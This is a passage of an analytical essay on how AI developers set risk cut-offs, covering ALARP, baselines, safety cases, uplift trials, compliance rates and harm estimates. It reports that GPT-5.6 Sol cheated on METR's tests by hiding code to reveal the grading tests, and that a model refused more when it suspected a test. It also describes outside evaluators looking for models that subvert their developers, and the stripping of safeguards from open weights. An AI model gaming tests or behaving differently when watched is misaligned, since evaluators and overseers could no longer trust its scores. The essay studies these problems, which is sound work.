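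For sound welds, the inspector's fee is mostly wasted, and the cheapest option is a mixed approach, in which the classifier sends suspected serious flaws to an inspector and handles the rest itself. If the three types of flaw in the study are equally common, the mixed approach becomes the best choice overall once about 84.5% of welds are sound. Di Francesco and colleagues therefore also arrive at a cut-off, but they derive it from costs and error rates, so anyone who disputes an input can recalculate it.

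They use the same method to decide when to stop testing. For 100 X-rays of welds with lack of penetration, perfect knowledge of the classifier's reliability would be worth at most £5,107. They would pay no more than that for further tests, and regard the risk as ALARP once testing costs more than it is worth. This is more lenient than the usual rule, under which the cost must *grossly* outweigh the benefit. If "grossly" meant three times, the operator would have to spend up to about £15,300. Someone has to choose that multiple, and like a cut-off, it can change the verdict.

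ALARP also needs an upper limit on risk, because a safeguard's cost doesn't show how large the remaining risk is. Suppose an AI model adds $500 million of expected harm a year, and the best remaining safeguard would cost $200 million a year and prevent $5 million of harm. The safeguard's cost is 40 times its benefit, so ALARP doesn't require it, and the developer could release the model with the full $500 million of expected harm. British nuclear regulation prevents this by applying ALARP only to risks below an upper limit. Di Francesco and colleagues require the remaining risk to be "tolerable" but do not say how large a tolerable risk can be.

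A defender of ALARP could reply that withholding the model is also a way to reduce risk, and that its cost is the loss of the model's benefits. If the benefits were worth $300 million a year, withholding the model would prevent more harm than it gave up in benefits, so the developer should withhold it. But if the developer expected $30 billion of benefits, withholding would cost 60 times as much as it saved, and ALARP would permit release. Without an upper limit on risk, large enough benefits can justify any risk, even if most of the benefits go to people who do not bear the risk.

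### Judging a model by what it adds

Many arguments for release depend on marginal risk. A developer may accept that its model could help a criminal but argue that criminals can already get nearly the same help elsewhere. This comparison is relevant because withholding a new model does not remove the older ones.

The result depends on the baseline, and developers have no common one. Anthropic has used the internet, and METR's template uses earlier models. A developer that chooses its baseline after seeing the results can pick the one that makes its model look harmless. A baseline describes the world that a model enters, and in the risk management process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation establishes this kind of context while planning, before it analyses any risk.

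In the earlier example of a moving baseline, each of ten models added the same $9 million of harm. A percentage limit is even more lenient, because the permitted increase grows with every release. Suppose that criminals attempt an attack 100 times a year, that 1% of attempts succeed without AI, and that each success costs $10 million. Every developer follows the rule that a new model may make success at most a tenth more likely than the best model on the market does. Ten models in a row each raise the chance of success by the full tenth.

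| Release | Chance of success | Expected harm a year | Added to the previous level | Added to the level without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | $10.0 million | – | – |
| 1st | 1.10% | $11.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 4th | 1.46% | $14.6 million | $1.3 million | $4.6 million |
| 5th | 1.61% | $16.1 million | $1.5 million | $6.1 million |
| 10th | 2.59% | $25.9 million | $2.4 million | $15.9 million |

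Every release meets the rule, yet the expected harm ends up at 2.6 times its starting level. If the developers had also agreed to cap the total at 50% above the level without AI, the fifth model would have failed.

The tenth developer can fairly object that withholding its model would prevent only $2.4 million of harm, since the other $13.5 million comes from models it may not have made. That objection is weaker if some of those models were its own. The form of release also matters, because downloadable weights become a lasting part of the baseline, whereas the developer of a model behind an API can still withdraw it or add safeguards. If a second developer treats the first one's API as permanent, both have a reason to leave things as they are.

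A developer can compare a new model with the previous one to see what deploying it would change, or with a fixed baseline to see how the changes add up over successive deployments. Either way, someone must still decide how large an increase is acceptable.

### The cut-off inside "safe enough"

Critics object that a judgement with no cut-off set beforehand can always end in approval. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system "does not pose unacceptable risk", so anyone who accepts a safety case must have some idea of how much risk is unacceptable. If they do not write it down, they can change it to suit the model under review.

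An unwritten limit also makes disagreements harder to understand. Suppose two reviewers read the same safety case and both conclude that the model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. One would accept up to 5% and approves the release, while the other would accept only 1% and rejects it. They agree about the evidence, but unless they state their limits, they may spend weeks arguing about it.

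OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. The framework sets no numerical cut-off for "sufficiently", so an outsider who thought the leaders had been too lenient could not point to one they had ignored.

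Practice in other industries supports the critics. In the standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses the risk. A developer that runs its tests first and then argues that the results are acceptable reverses this order.

Pressure to launch makes this a practical concern. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has left the company. He said in October 2026 that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is only one person's account, but Robinson wrote the kind of document in which a company argues that a model is safe enough.

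However, open-ended judgement does not always favour release. OpenAI decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, and in August it held back its largest planned training run until it had "more evidence of alignment". But in the statement Help Net Security quotes, OpenAI did not specify what evidence would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the same standard when it decided to proceed.

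OpenAI's guidelines still include some cut-offs. According to The Indian Express, they call for "specific blocking thresholds" related to signs that a model recognises when it is being tested. A cut-off is sensible here because good behaviour that occurs only in tests would undermine much of the other evidence in the safety case.

### Saying in advance what would overturn the conclusion

Defenders of safety cases can partly answer the objection by stating defeating conditions, which are results that would overturn the conclusion. A developer that publishes these conditions before testing cannot easily explain away a bad result. Showing that none of them has been met does not by itself justify release.

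An outside review that began in November 2026 shows what such conditions could look like. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi describes how Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will test four claims about OpenAI's models:

- Training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
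- The models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

A single confirmed attempt would refute the claim about use inside the company, but people must agree on what counts as an attempt. thezvi argues that OpenAI should record an incident whenever a model intends or tries to misbehave, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up for tactical reasons.

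The claim about red-teaming is harder to settle, because failing to find subversion is weaker evidence than finding it. If testers run 10,000 trials and see no subversion, the true rate could still be as high as 0.037%, or about 370 cases per million uses. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one case could do, so arguing from all the evidence still requires a limit on tolerable harm.

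Someone other than the developer also needs to look for defeating conditions. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm a finding. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

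OpenAI signed similar agreements with three other organisations, but the four assessments are limited. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than METR had proposed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's study of the inner workings of models is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can see documents from the company's safety cases, but it may learn how test results affect release decisions only in a planned second phase in early 2027.

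thezvi points out that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and that the access falls well short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They are in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their concern about access.

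OpenAI has since proposed combining fixed limits with safety arguments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on the capabilities of AI systems. Each time its models were about to exceed a limit, a company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the evidence a company presents to focus on how well people can monitor the model.

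The company would base the limits mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but also on other tests. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower perplexity indicates a more capable model. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published perplexity values for its own models, but it calculated them with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

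## Whether accuracy and compliance scores track harm

Provisional cut-offs, derived cut-offs and safety cases all rely on test scores, and assume that a model with a higher score for dangerous knowledge, or for answering harmful requests, would cause more harm. Researchers can check part of this assumption for accuracy scores by giving people a model and measuring what they achieve with it. For compliance scores, they can vary the requests, the number of attempts or the safeguards and measure how much the rate changes.

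### What novices achieve with a model's help

By mid-2025, the best language models outscored experts on several written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

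Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four participants with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

This result does not show that the models were useless. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

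Whether such a result falls within a limit depends on whether the limit is set in percentage points or in dollars of expected harm. Raman and colleagues suggested a limit of 25 percentage points on uplift. At the top of the interval, models would multiply the 6.6% success rate without them by 2.6, to about 17%. This is an increase of 11 points, well within that limit. But expected harm rises in proportion to the chance of success. For an attack that already causes $10 million of harm a year, the same multiplier would add $16 million, more than the $10 million limit in the earlier examples.

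The other results lean towards a benefit. Participants with models did better on four of the five tasks, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly misses the usual 0.05 significance level. They also tended to get further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of participants with models completed the step. Because the planned analyses had so few successes, Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, though the interval around that estimate also includes no effect.

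*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with models from about the same period. The 57 participants answered biology questions or did programming tasks on a computer, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task. Participants with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no models and at most 30 minutes per question.

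| What people did | Study | Success or accuracy with models, relative to without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tasks on a computer | Zhang and colleagues | 4.16 times | 2.63–6.87 |
| A typical laboratory task | Hong and colleagues | 1.42 times | 0.74–2.62 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | 0.79 times | 0.24–2.62 |

The measured benefit is much smaller in the laboratory. The studies differed in their participants and tasks, and Zhang and colleagues did not assign everyone at random, so the setting may not explain the whole gap, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. Participants in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because handling skills are easier to learn by watching. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task.

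People also fail to get all the help a model could give them. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. A model's test accuracy can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice, though an expert who knows what to ask may get more help from it.

Neither study shows how much current models help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because models have since improved and 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. The trial was also easier than a real attack, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

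After the trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the yield that counted as success in virus production to a fifth of the original value. They did this before anyone analysing the results knew which participants had used models, so they could not have chosen the new value to favour either group. AI developers rarely have this protection, because they usually know which model would pass under a new cut-off.

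### What a cyber test leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that cyber evaluations have a similar gap between scores and harm. They measured the accuracy and compliance of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then asked how much difference the models' help would make to an attacker.

The test has 100 requests based on a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Each is for a small piece of technical help, such as searching a computer's files for access keys. The researchers graded the answers automatically, by looking for required phrases or running the code in an isolated environment. The models answered 90–99% of the requests, and 33–55% of their answers were correct.

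Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate even though the model answers nearly everything and is right about half the time. Its help would speed up techniques that attackers already know, but it would not greatly reduce their costs or let them attack many more victims at once, and users would still need technical knowledge. Accuracy and compliance scores do not measure any of these factors.

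This judgement is based on reasoning rather than observations of attackers. It applies only to models that answer questions in a chat, not to agents that carry out attacks themselves. Lukošiūtė and Swanda say they would worry more about a model with downloadable weights, no safety training and much higher accuracy.

A test can also measure a skill that attackers do not want. Studies of phishing usually test whether a model can write a convincing email. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley, who argues that scammers deliberately write emails that most people will recognise as scams, so that only the most gullible reply. If he is right, a model that writes more convincing emails may be no more useful for this kind of fraud.

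Two models with the same accuracy could also pose very different risks if one is so cheap that criminals make many more attempts. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an estimate by METR that AI costs about one-thirtieth as much as human labour for tasks both can do. They recommend including such costs in evaluations and comparing models with the tools that attackers already have.

One objection is that nobody can predict which abilities will become dangerous, so testers should measure many of them as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that any risk assessment will miss things, but reply that researchers still have to set priorities. The objection supports using accuracy as an early warning, but not as a measure of harm.

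### How the choice of requests changes compliance

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote two versions of each request. The bare version states the malicious purpose. The full version asks for help in neutral technical terms and includes the details a real user would give. They also tried 40 blunt requests from HarmBench and a sample of 100 from CyberSecEval 2, two publicly available safety tests. The table gives the share of each set that the models answered.

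| Model | HarmBench | CyberSecEval 2 | Bare intent | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 50% | 64% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 45% | 68% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 60% | 81% | 90% |

Claude and GPT-4 would pass a 20% cut-off on HarmBench but fail it on the other three sets. The models' ranking also changes, with Gemini having the highest rate on three sets and the lowest on the full requests.

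A high compliance rate on the full requests is not necessarily a failure. Some of them have ordinary uses, such as permanently erasing a disk, and a model that refused 95% of them would be little use to a system administrator. No single compliance cut-off can be right for all four sets, so a developer has to say which requests its cut-off applies to and why a model should refuse them.

Attackers, however, can choose their wording, so the compliance rate on blunt requests mainly describes how a model treats those who announce what they are doing. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards. This shows that someone with a plausible task may rarely meet a refusal, but it does not give a compliance rate for criminals, because the participants were working on test questions, not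 planning attacks.

A model may also refuse more often because it detects a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its written reasoning did not mention a test, and 79.8% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its safety.

Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because the most obviously harmful ones may also look most like tests. When each prompt counts equally, the refusal rates are 39% and 74%. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences into the model's reasoning. The refusal rate was 21.9 points higher after a sentence about testing its ability to refuse than after one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.) They chose the 55 prompts because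 these often made the model mention a test, so the effect on a typical test is probably smaller. Still, a compliance rate measured in a test may understate compliance in real use.

### Two risks behind a rate of 5%

Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests, roughly the limit that xAI once used. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance of at least one answer in *n* attempts is

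1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance of getting at least one answer is 51% after 14 attempts and 95% after 59, which would take a user about an hour at one attempt a minute.

But a model could also answer the same one in 20 requests every time and always refuse the rest. Repeating a refused request would then achieve nothing, but anyone making one of the requests it does answer would get an answer on the first attempt. The table compares the two models on a test of 100 requests.

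| | Every request has a 5% chance each time | Five requests always work, 95 never do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers when each request runs once | About 5 | 5 |
| Answers when each request runs 20 times | About 100 of 2,000 | 100 of 2,000 |
| Different requests answered at least once in 20 runs | About 64 | 5 |
| Chance of an answer to a randomly chosen request within 59 attempts | 95% | 5% |

Two models can both have a 5% compliance rate, however often testers repeat the test, and still need different safeguards. If a model has a 5% chance of complying with each request, the developer can limit repeated attempts and ban accounts that make too many. If it always complies with the same five requests out of 100, such limits do nothing, and the developer has to find out what the five requests are. They might be harmless, or one might ask about the hardest step in making a weapon.

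Testers can distinguish these cases by running each request many times and publishing the results for each one. Even then, this is difficult with a small test. The FAR.AI chemistry test had 39 requests, so two that always work would give a rate of 5%, and two requests are little evidence of what else the model might answer.

Real models fall somewhere between the two. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's results suggest that rewording a refused request may work better than repeating it.

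### Models without their safeguards

All these rates apply only while the safeguards are in place, and users can remove safeguards from models with downloadable weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much removing them changes the scores of two model families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. The models range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters (individual weights).

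Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests. After the researchers removed the safeguards, the models answered up to 95%, and their accuracy on hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The original compliance rate is therefore a poor measure of the risk of releasing the weights.

Low compliance can hide differences in capability between models. Accuracy on hazardous biology rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities". If both models answered 4% of requests, the products would look nearly the same, at 2.2% and 3.4%. At 95% compliance, they would be 52% and 81%. A developer that tested only the safeguarded versions might conclude that the larger model was about as safe as the smaller one.

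These results come from 2024 models with fairly simple safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues did not test models with safeguards designed to resist removal. Steady accuracy on multiple-choice questions after safeguards are removed also does not mean that a model is still as useful. Some of the study's removal methods reduced the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10–30 percentage points, although another left it almost unchanged.

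### What the product of two scores means

The earlier example of a derived cut-off multiplied accuracy by compliance. The product equals the share of requests that receive a correct answer only if the model is as likely to be right on the requests it answers as it would be on those it refuses.

Suppose a model is able to answer half of all dangerous requests correctly and complies with half. Multiplying the two rates gives 25%, but the share of requests it actually answers correctly can range from zero, if it refuses every request it could answer correctly, to 50%, if it complies with exactly those requests. In general, with accuracy *a* and compliance *c*, the share lies between *a* + *c* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *c*.

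In the FAR.AI comparison, GPT-4o has about 72% accuracy and 50% compliance, which gives a range of 22–50% if both scores hold for the same requests. Even 22% is well above the limits of 1% and 10% in the earlier example, so GPT-4o fails both even if the product of its two scores is inexact. For a model near a limit, the result could depend on whether the product is exact.

The accuracy figure must also exclude the effect of refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues do this by checking which of the four answer options the model assigns the highest probability, even if it would have refused to reply. If a tester instead marks refusals as wrong answers and then multiplies accuracy by compliance, each refusal counts twice and the model looks safer than it is.

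In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a different composite, which accounts for how dangerous the answers are. They put 200 open-ended chemistry and biology questions to 12 commercial models. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100, based on how complete it was, how easily someone could carry it out, how available the necessary resources were and how far it went beyond public sources. The composite, "expected harm", is the share of questions answered multiplied by the average score of those answers.

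GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every question, with an average severity of 69.6, so its expected harm is also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered only 89.5%, but with an average severity of 77.1, so its expected harm is 69.0. A cut-off on expected harm would barely distinguish the two models. An attacker might still prefer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because a refusal matters little if another attempt succeeds, while a better answer could make the difference between failure and success.

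Despite its name, this composite is measured in points on Jin and colleagues' scoring scale, and they do not interpret it as a probability of harm. It is a true average of severity only if each point represents the same amount of danger and all four parts of the score deserve equal weight. That may well be false, because if an attack needs complete instructions, an answer that scores 80 could be far more than twice as dangerous as one that scores 40. The composite also leaves out users' intentions and the conditions in which they use the model.

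The AI judge's scores also call for caution. On 50 answers that three human experts also scored, the judge's average was 60, while the experts' averages ranged from 36 to 46. A severity cut-off of 50 would therefore class the average answer as dangerous on the judge's scores but not on any expert's. The judge and the experts agreed more closely, though far from perfectly, on how the answers ranked, so Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models.

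They also publish the parts of the composite separately, along with each model's knowledge and resistance to pressure over several rounds of conversation. Models that resisted better did not give less dangerous answers when they complied. With 12 models the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a low compliance rate does not ensure that the answers a model gives when it complies will be mild.

Only 304 of the 3,773 questions behind Jin and colleagues' knowledge score concern specific hazards, and the rest cover the science that someone would need first. When they counted only those 304, one model's accuracy fell by 7.3 points, though the order of the models stayed much the same. The mix of easy background questions and specific ones can therefore move a model across an accuracy cut-off, a limitation that many accuracy tests share.

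### When a scoring rule decides the verdict

Testers must also decide how to count results that are neither clear successes nor clear failures. For GPT-Rosalind-6, counting refusals as correct answers moved the score across OpenAI's 80% cut-off.

Jin and colleagues had to decide how to count empty replies. Claude Opus 4.5 gave no answer to 23% of the questions. It refused 3.5% in words, and the other 19.5% came back empty, probably because a filter outside the model had blocked them. If empty replies count as refusals, the model's expected harm is 58.3, the lowest of all 12 models. If the model would have answered those questions with its usual severity, its expected harm is 73.0. The model would therefore meet a hypothetical cut-off of 70 only if empty replies count as refusals.

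The right rule can depend on how the model is released. Public API users receive nothing when the filter blocks an answer, so an empty reply can reasonably count as a refusal. For a trusted customer whose filters are off, the higher figure is more accurate.

Cheating causes a similar problem in capability tests. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that would grade its work.

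| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, the standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The verdict at any cut-off between 11.3 and 71 hours, such as a 40-hour working week, would depend on the rule used. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's result, so the standard rule makes Sol look unexceptional.

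The best way to score a model that breaks into a test's hidden files depends on the harm in question. The break-in is some evidence of skill at attacking software, so ignoring it could understate the cyber risk. But it does not show that the model can complete a week of research, and counting it as success would overstate that ability.

Even when a model passes a test without cheating, its score can overstate what it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. A 50% horizon is also of little use for predicting performance on tasks in which a single failure would ruin the attempt. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

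A time horizon also has to be linked to harm. METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 described one level of concern as AI systems making AI researchers more than ten times as fast. To turn this into a cut-off in hours, an analyst would have to estimate how much a model with a given time horizon speeds up real research. This estimate can go wrong in the same way as predicting laboratory success from a biology test.

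The missing link between scores and harm matters less when a model is only a small advance on one already judged low-risk. METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR considered none of its three figures robust. It still concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI.

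## Whether the risk behind a cut-off can be estimated

To derive a cut-off from tolerable harm, a developer needs estimates of how many attacks people attempt, how often they succeed and how much harm each success causes. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) looked for such estimates in the three risk areas that the leading companies track: cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. They want minimum thresholds that all companies would share and outsiders could check. They arrived at a dollar figure for cyberattacks and a limit for AI research that does not refer to harm, but they did not arrive at a figure for biological weapons.

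### Putting a price on cyberattacks

For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year, the chance of success and the harm per success, then estimate how much AI adds to this figure. They add up the results for all attack types and multiply the total by an exposure multiplier, which adjusts for how the model is released. The multiplier is 1 for a public API and 2 for downloadable weights, because users can copy the weights, modify them and remove their safeguards. A multiplier of 0.01 would mean that access controls prevent 99% of the harm that a public API would allow.

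Anterola and colleagues use a baseline for cybercrime without AI of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate comes from an earlier study that combined surveys of crime victims in Britain and the US with worldwide spending on cybersecurity. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack and estimate what a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add to each. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and a tenth as many again with it. They also assume that 60% of the extra attempts succeed and that each success costs $4 million:

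50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

Of these four inputs, only the 60% comes from a test of the model. The other three are Anterola and colleagues' own starting estimates, which they call priors and hope to replace with better evidence. They also chose the baseline figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the breakdown is not independent evidence about any one type.

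Across all ten types, the model adds $67.9 billion of harm a year if anyone can use it through a public API. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a reference figure taken from Californian law, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of the public API's level. Anterola and colleagues offer this as a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing access scheme meets it.

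### Which conclusions survive a change of inputs

The table gives the added harm per year at the middle and at both ends of the interval for the baseline.

| Release condition | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
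| Public API with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| API for approved users | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

The estimated added harm from the public API exceeds $1 billion at every baseline. The estimate leaves out how AI helps defenders, but even if they cancelled all the added harm from the four low-skill types of attack, such as phishing and email fraud, about $18 billion would remain.

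The conclusion would reverse only if several inputs were much too high at once. If the baseline is $100 billion and AI adds only a tenth of the extra attempts that Anterola and colleagues assume, the added harm is still $1.4 billion. It falls to $0.6 billion only if defenders also prevent three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill attacks. The estimate could also be too low, because AI agents working on their own could launch far more attacks than it accounts for.

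The conclusion about approved users is much less certain. Their exposure multipliers range from 0.001 for low-skill criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. Anterola and colleagues cite no source for these values. If the true values were all a little over three times as high, the added harm would exceed $1 billion even at the middle baseline. The 1.5% target is also uncertain, since it becomes 7.4% at the lowest baseline and 0.7% at the highest.

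The 60% success rate is also in doubt. Anterola and colleagues also estimated it by multiplying the chances of success for each phase of an attack, using figures from an earlier expert study, and got 8.4%. They leave the sevenfold difference as an open question. Using the lower figure would only reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from low-skill attacks.

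For the same reason, the estimate cannot supply a cut-off on the test behind the 60% figure, a simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed in six of ten attempts:

| Attacks completed | Estimated added harm a year (public API) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | $49.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 | $55.9 billion |
| 6 of 10 | $67.9 billion |

A model that never completes the attack still has an estimated risk of $49.9 billion, about fifty times the $1 billion reference. Nearly all of that comes from low-skill attacks, and the calculation does not link that part to the model's test results. A developer working backwards from a $1 billion limit would therefore find no score on this test low enough for a public API.

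### A trigger that needs only one success

Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their lowest cyber trigger differently. They use TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. A model crosses the trigger, and needs stronger safeguards, if the rate at which it completes all 32 steps is distinguishable from zero. The model may use up to 100 million tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, per attempt. Higher triggers would cover models that find software vulnerabilities on their own or break into well-defended targets.

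They prefer this trigger to a rate such as 5% because a specific percentage has to be justified, while the difference between never and sometimes is harder to dispute. No model completed the attack before 2026, so they regard the first completion as the start of a new stage. The first two models to complete it were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. They note that OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute had independently identified an important threshold at that level. They think the trigger would still be justified if the harm estimates changed.

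To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, they require the lower end of the exact confidence interval to be above zero. This does not give the protection they intend. For one success in ten trials, the lower end of the 95% interval is the true rate *p* at which ten trials would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.25%.

The lower end is above zero after a single success in any number of trials, even 1,000, so the rule means that one success is enough.

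A simpler defence is available. One genuine completion proves that a model can carry out the attack, so no confidence interval is needed. But luck still affects whether a model with a low success rate crosses the trigger, and the number of trials determines how much:

| True success rate | Chance of crossing in 10 trials | Chance of crossing in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
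| 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% |

A model has an even chance of crossing the trigger if its true rate is 6.7% with ten trials, or 0.7% with 100. Choosing the number of trials therefore has much the same effect as choosing a percentage, which Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid. They want evaluators to fix the number of trials in advance but do not recommend one.

The token limit matters in the same way. Success rates keep rising as models get more, so a model that fails every time with 100 million tokens might succeed with a higher limit. Anterola and colleagues point this out and make the limit part of the rule, but someone still has to justify choosing 100 million.

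To protect against one lucky run, a rule would need to set the threshold for the lower end above zero. With a threshold of 1%, for example, a model would need more than one success in ten to cross the trigger; two would be enough. With a threshold of 5%, it would need three, and GPT-5.5 would not cross the trigger.

The statistics for failures have a similar problem. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate of under 5% for three models that never completed the attack: Claude Opus 4.5 in 15 trials, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in ten each. But ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%, and 15 with a rate of up to 22%. As with refusals of harmful requests, the top of the interval falls below 5% only after 72 consecutive failures.

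| Model | Attacks completed | Exact 95% interval | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% | 22 |
| Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26–88% | 22 |

The completions alone do not show that GPT-5.5 is better at these attacks than Claude Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally good and completed two attacks between them, GPT-5.5 would complete both 24% of the time. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The average number of steps is better evidence that GPT-5.5 improved on Opus 4.6, although it cannot show whether a model can finish an attack.

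### Why biology gets no number

Expected harm from biological weapons has the same three factors, but Anterola and colleagues found no data for any of them. The number of sophisticated attacks in modern times is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there are no past attacks to check their estimates against.

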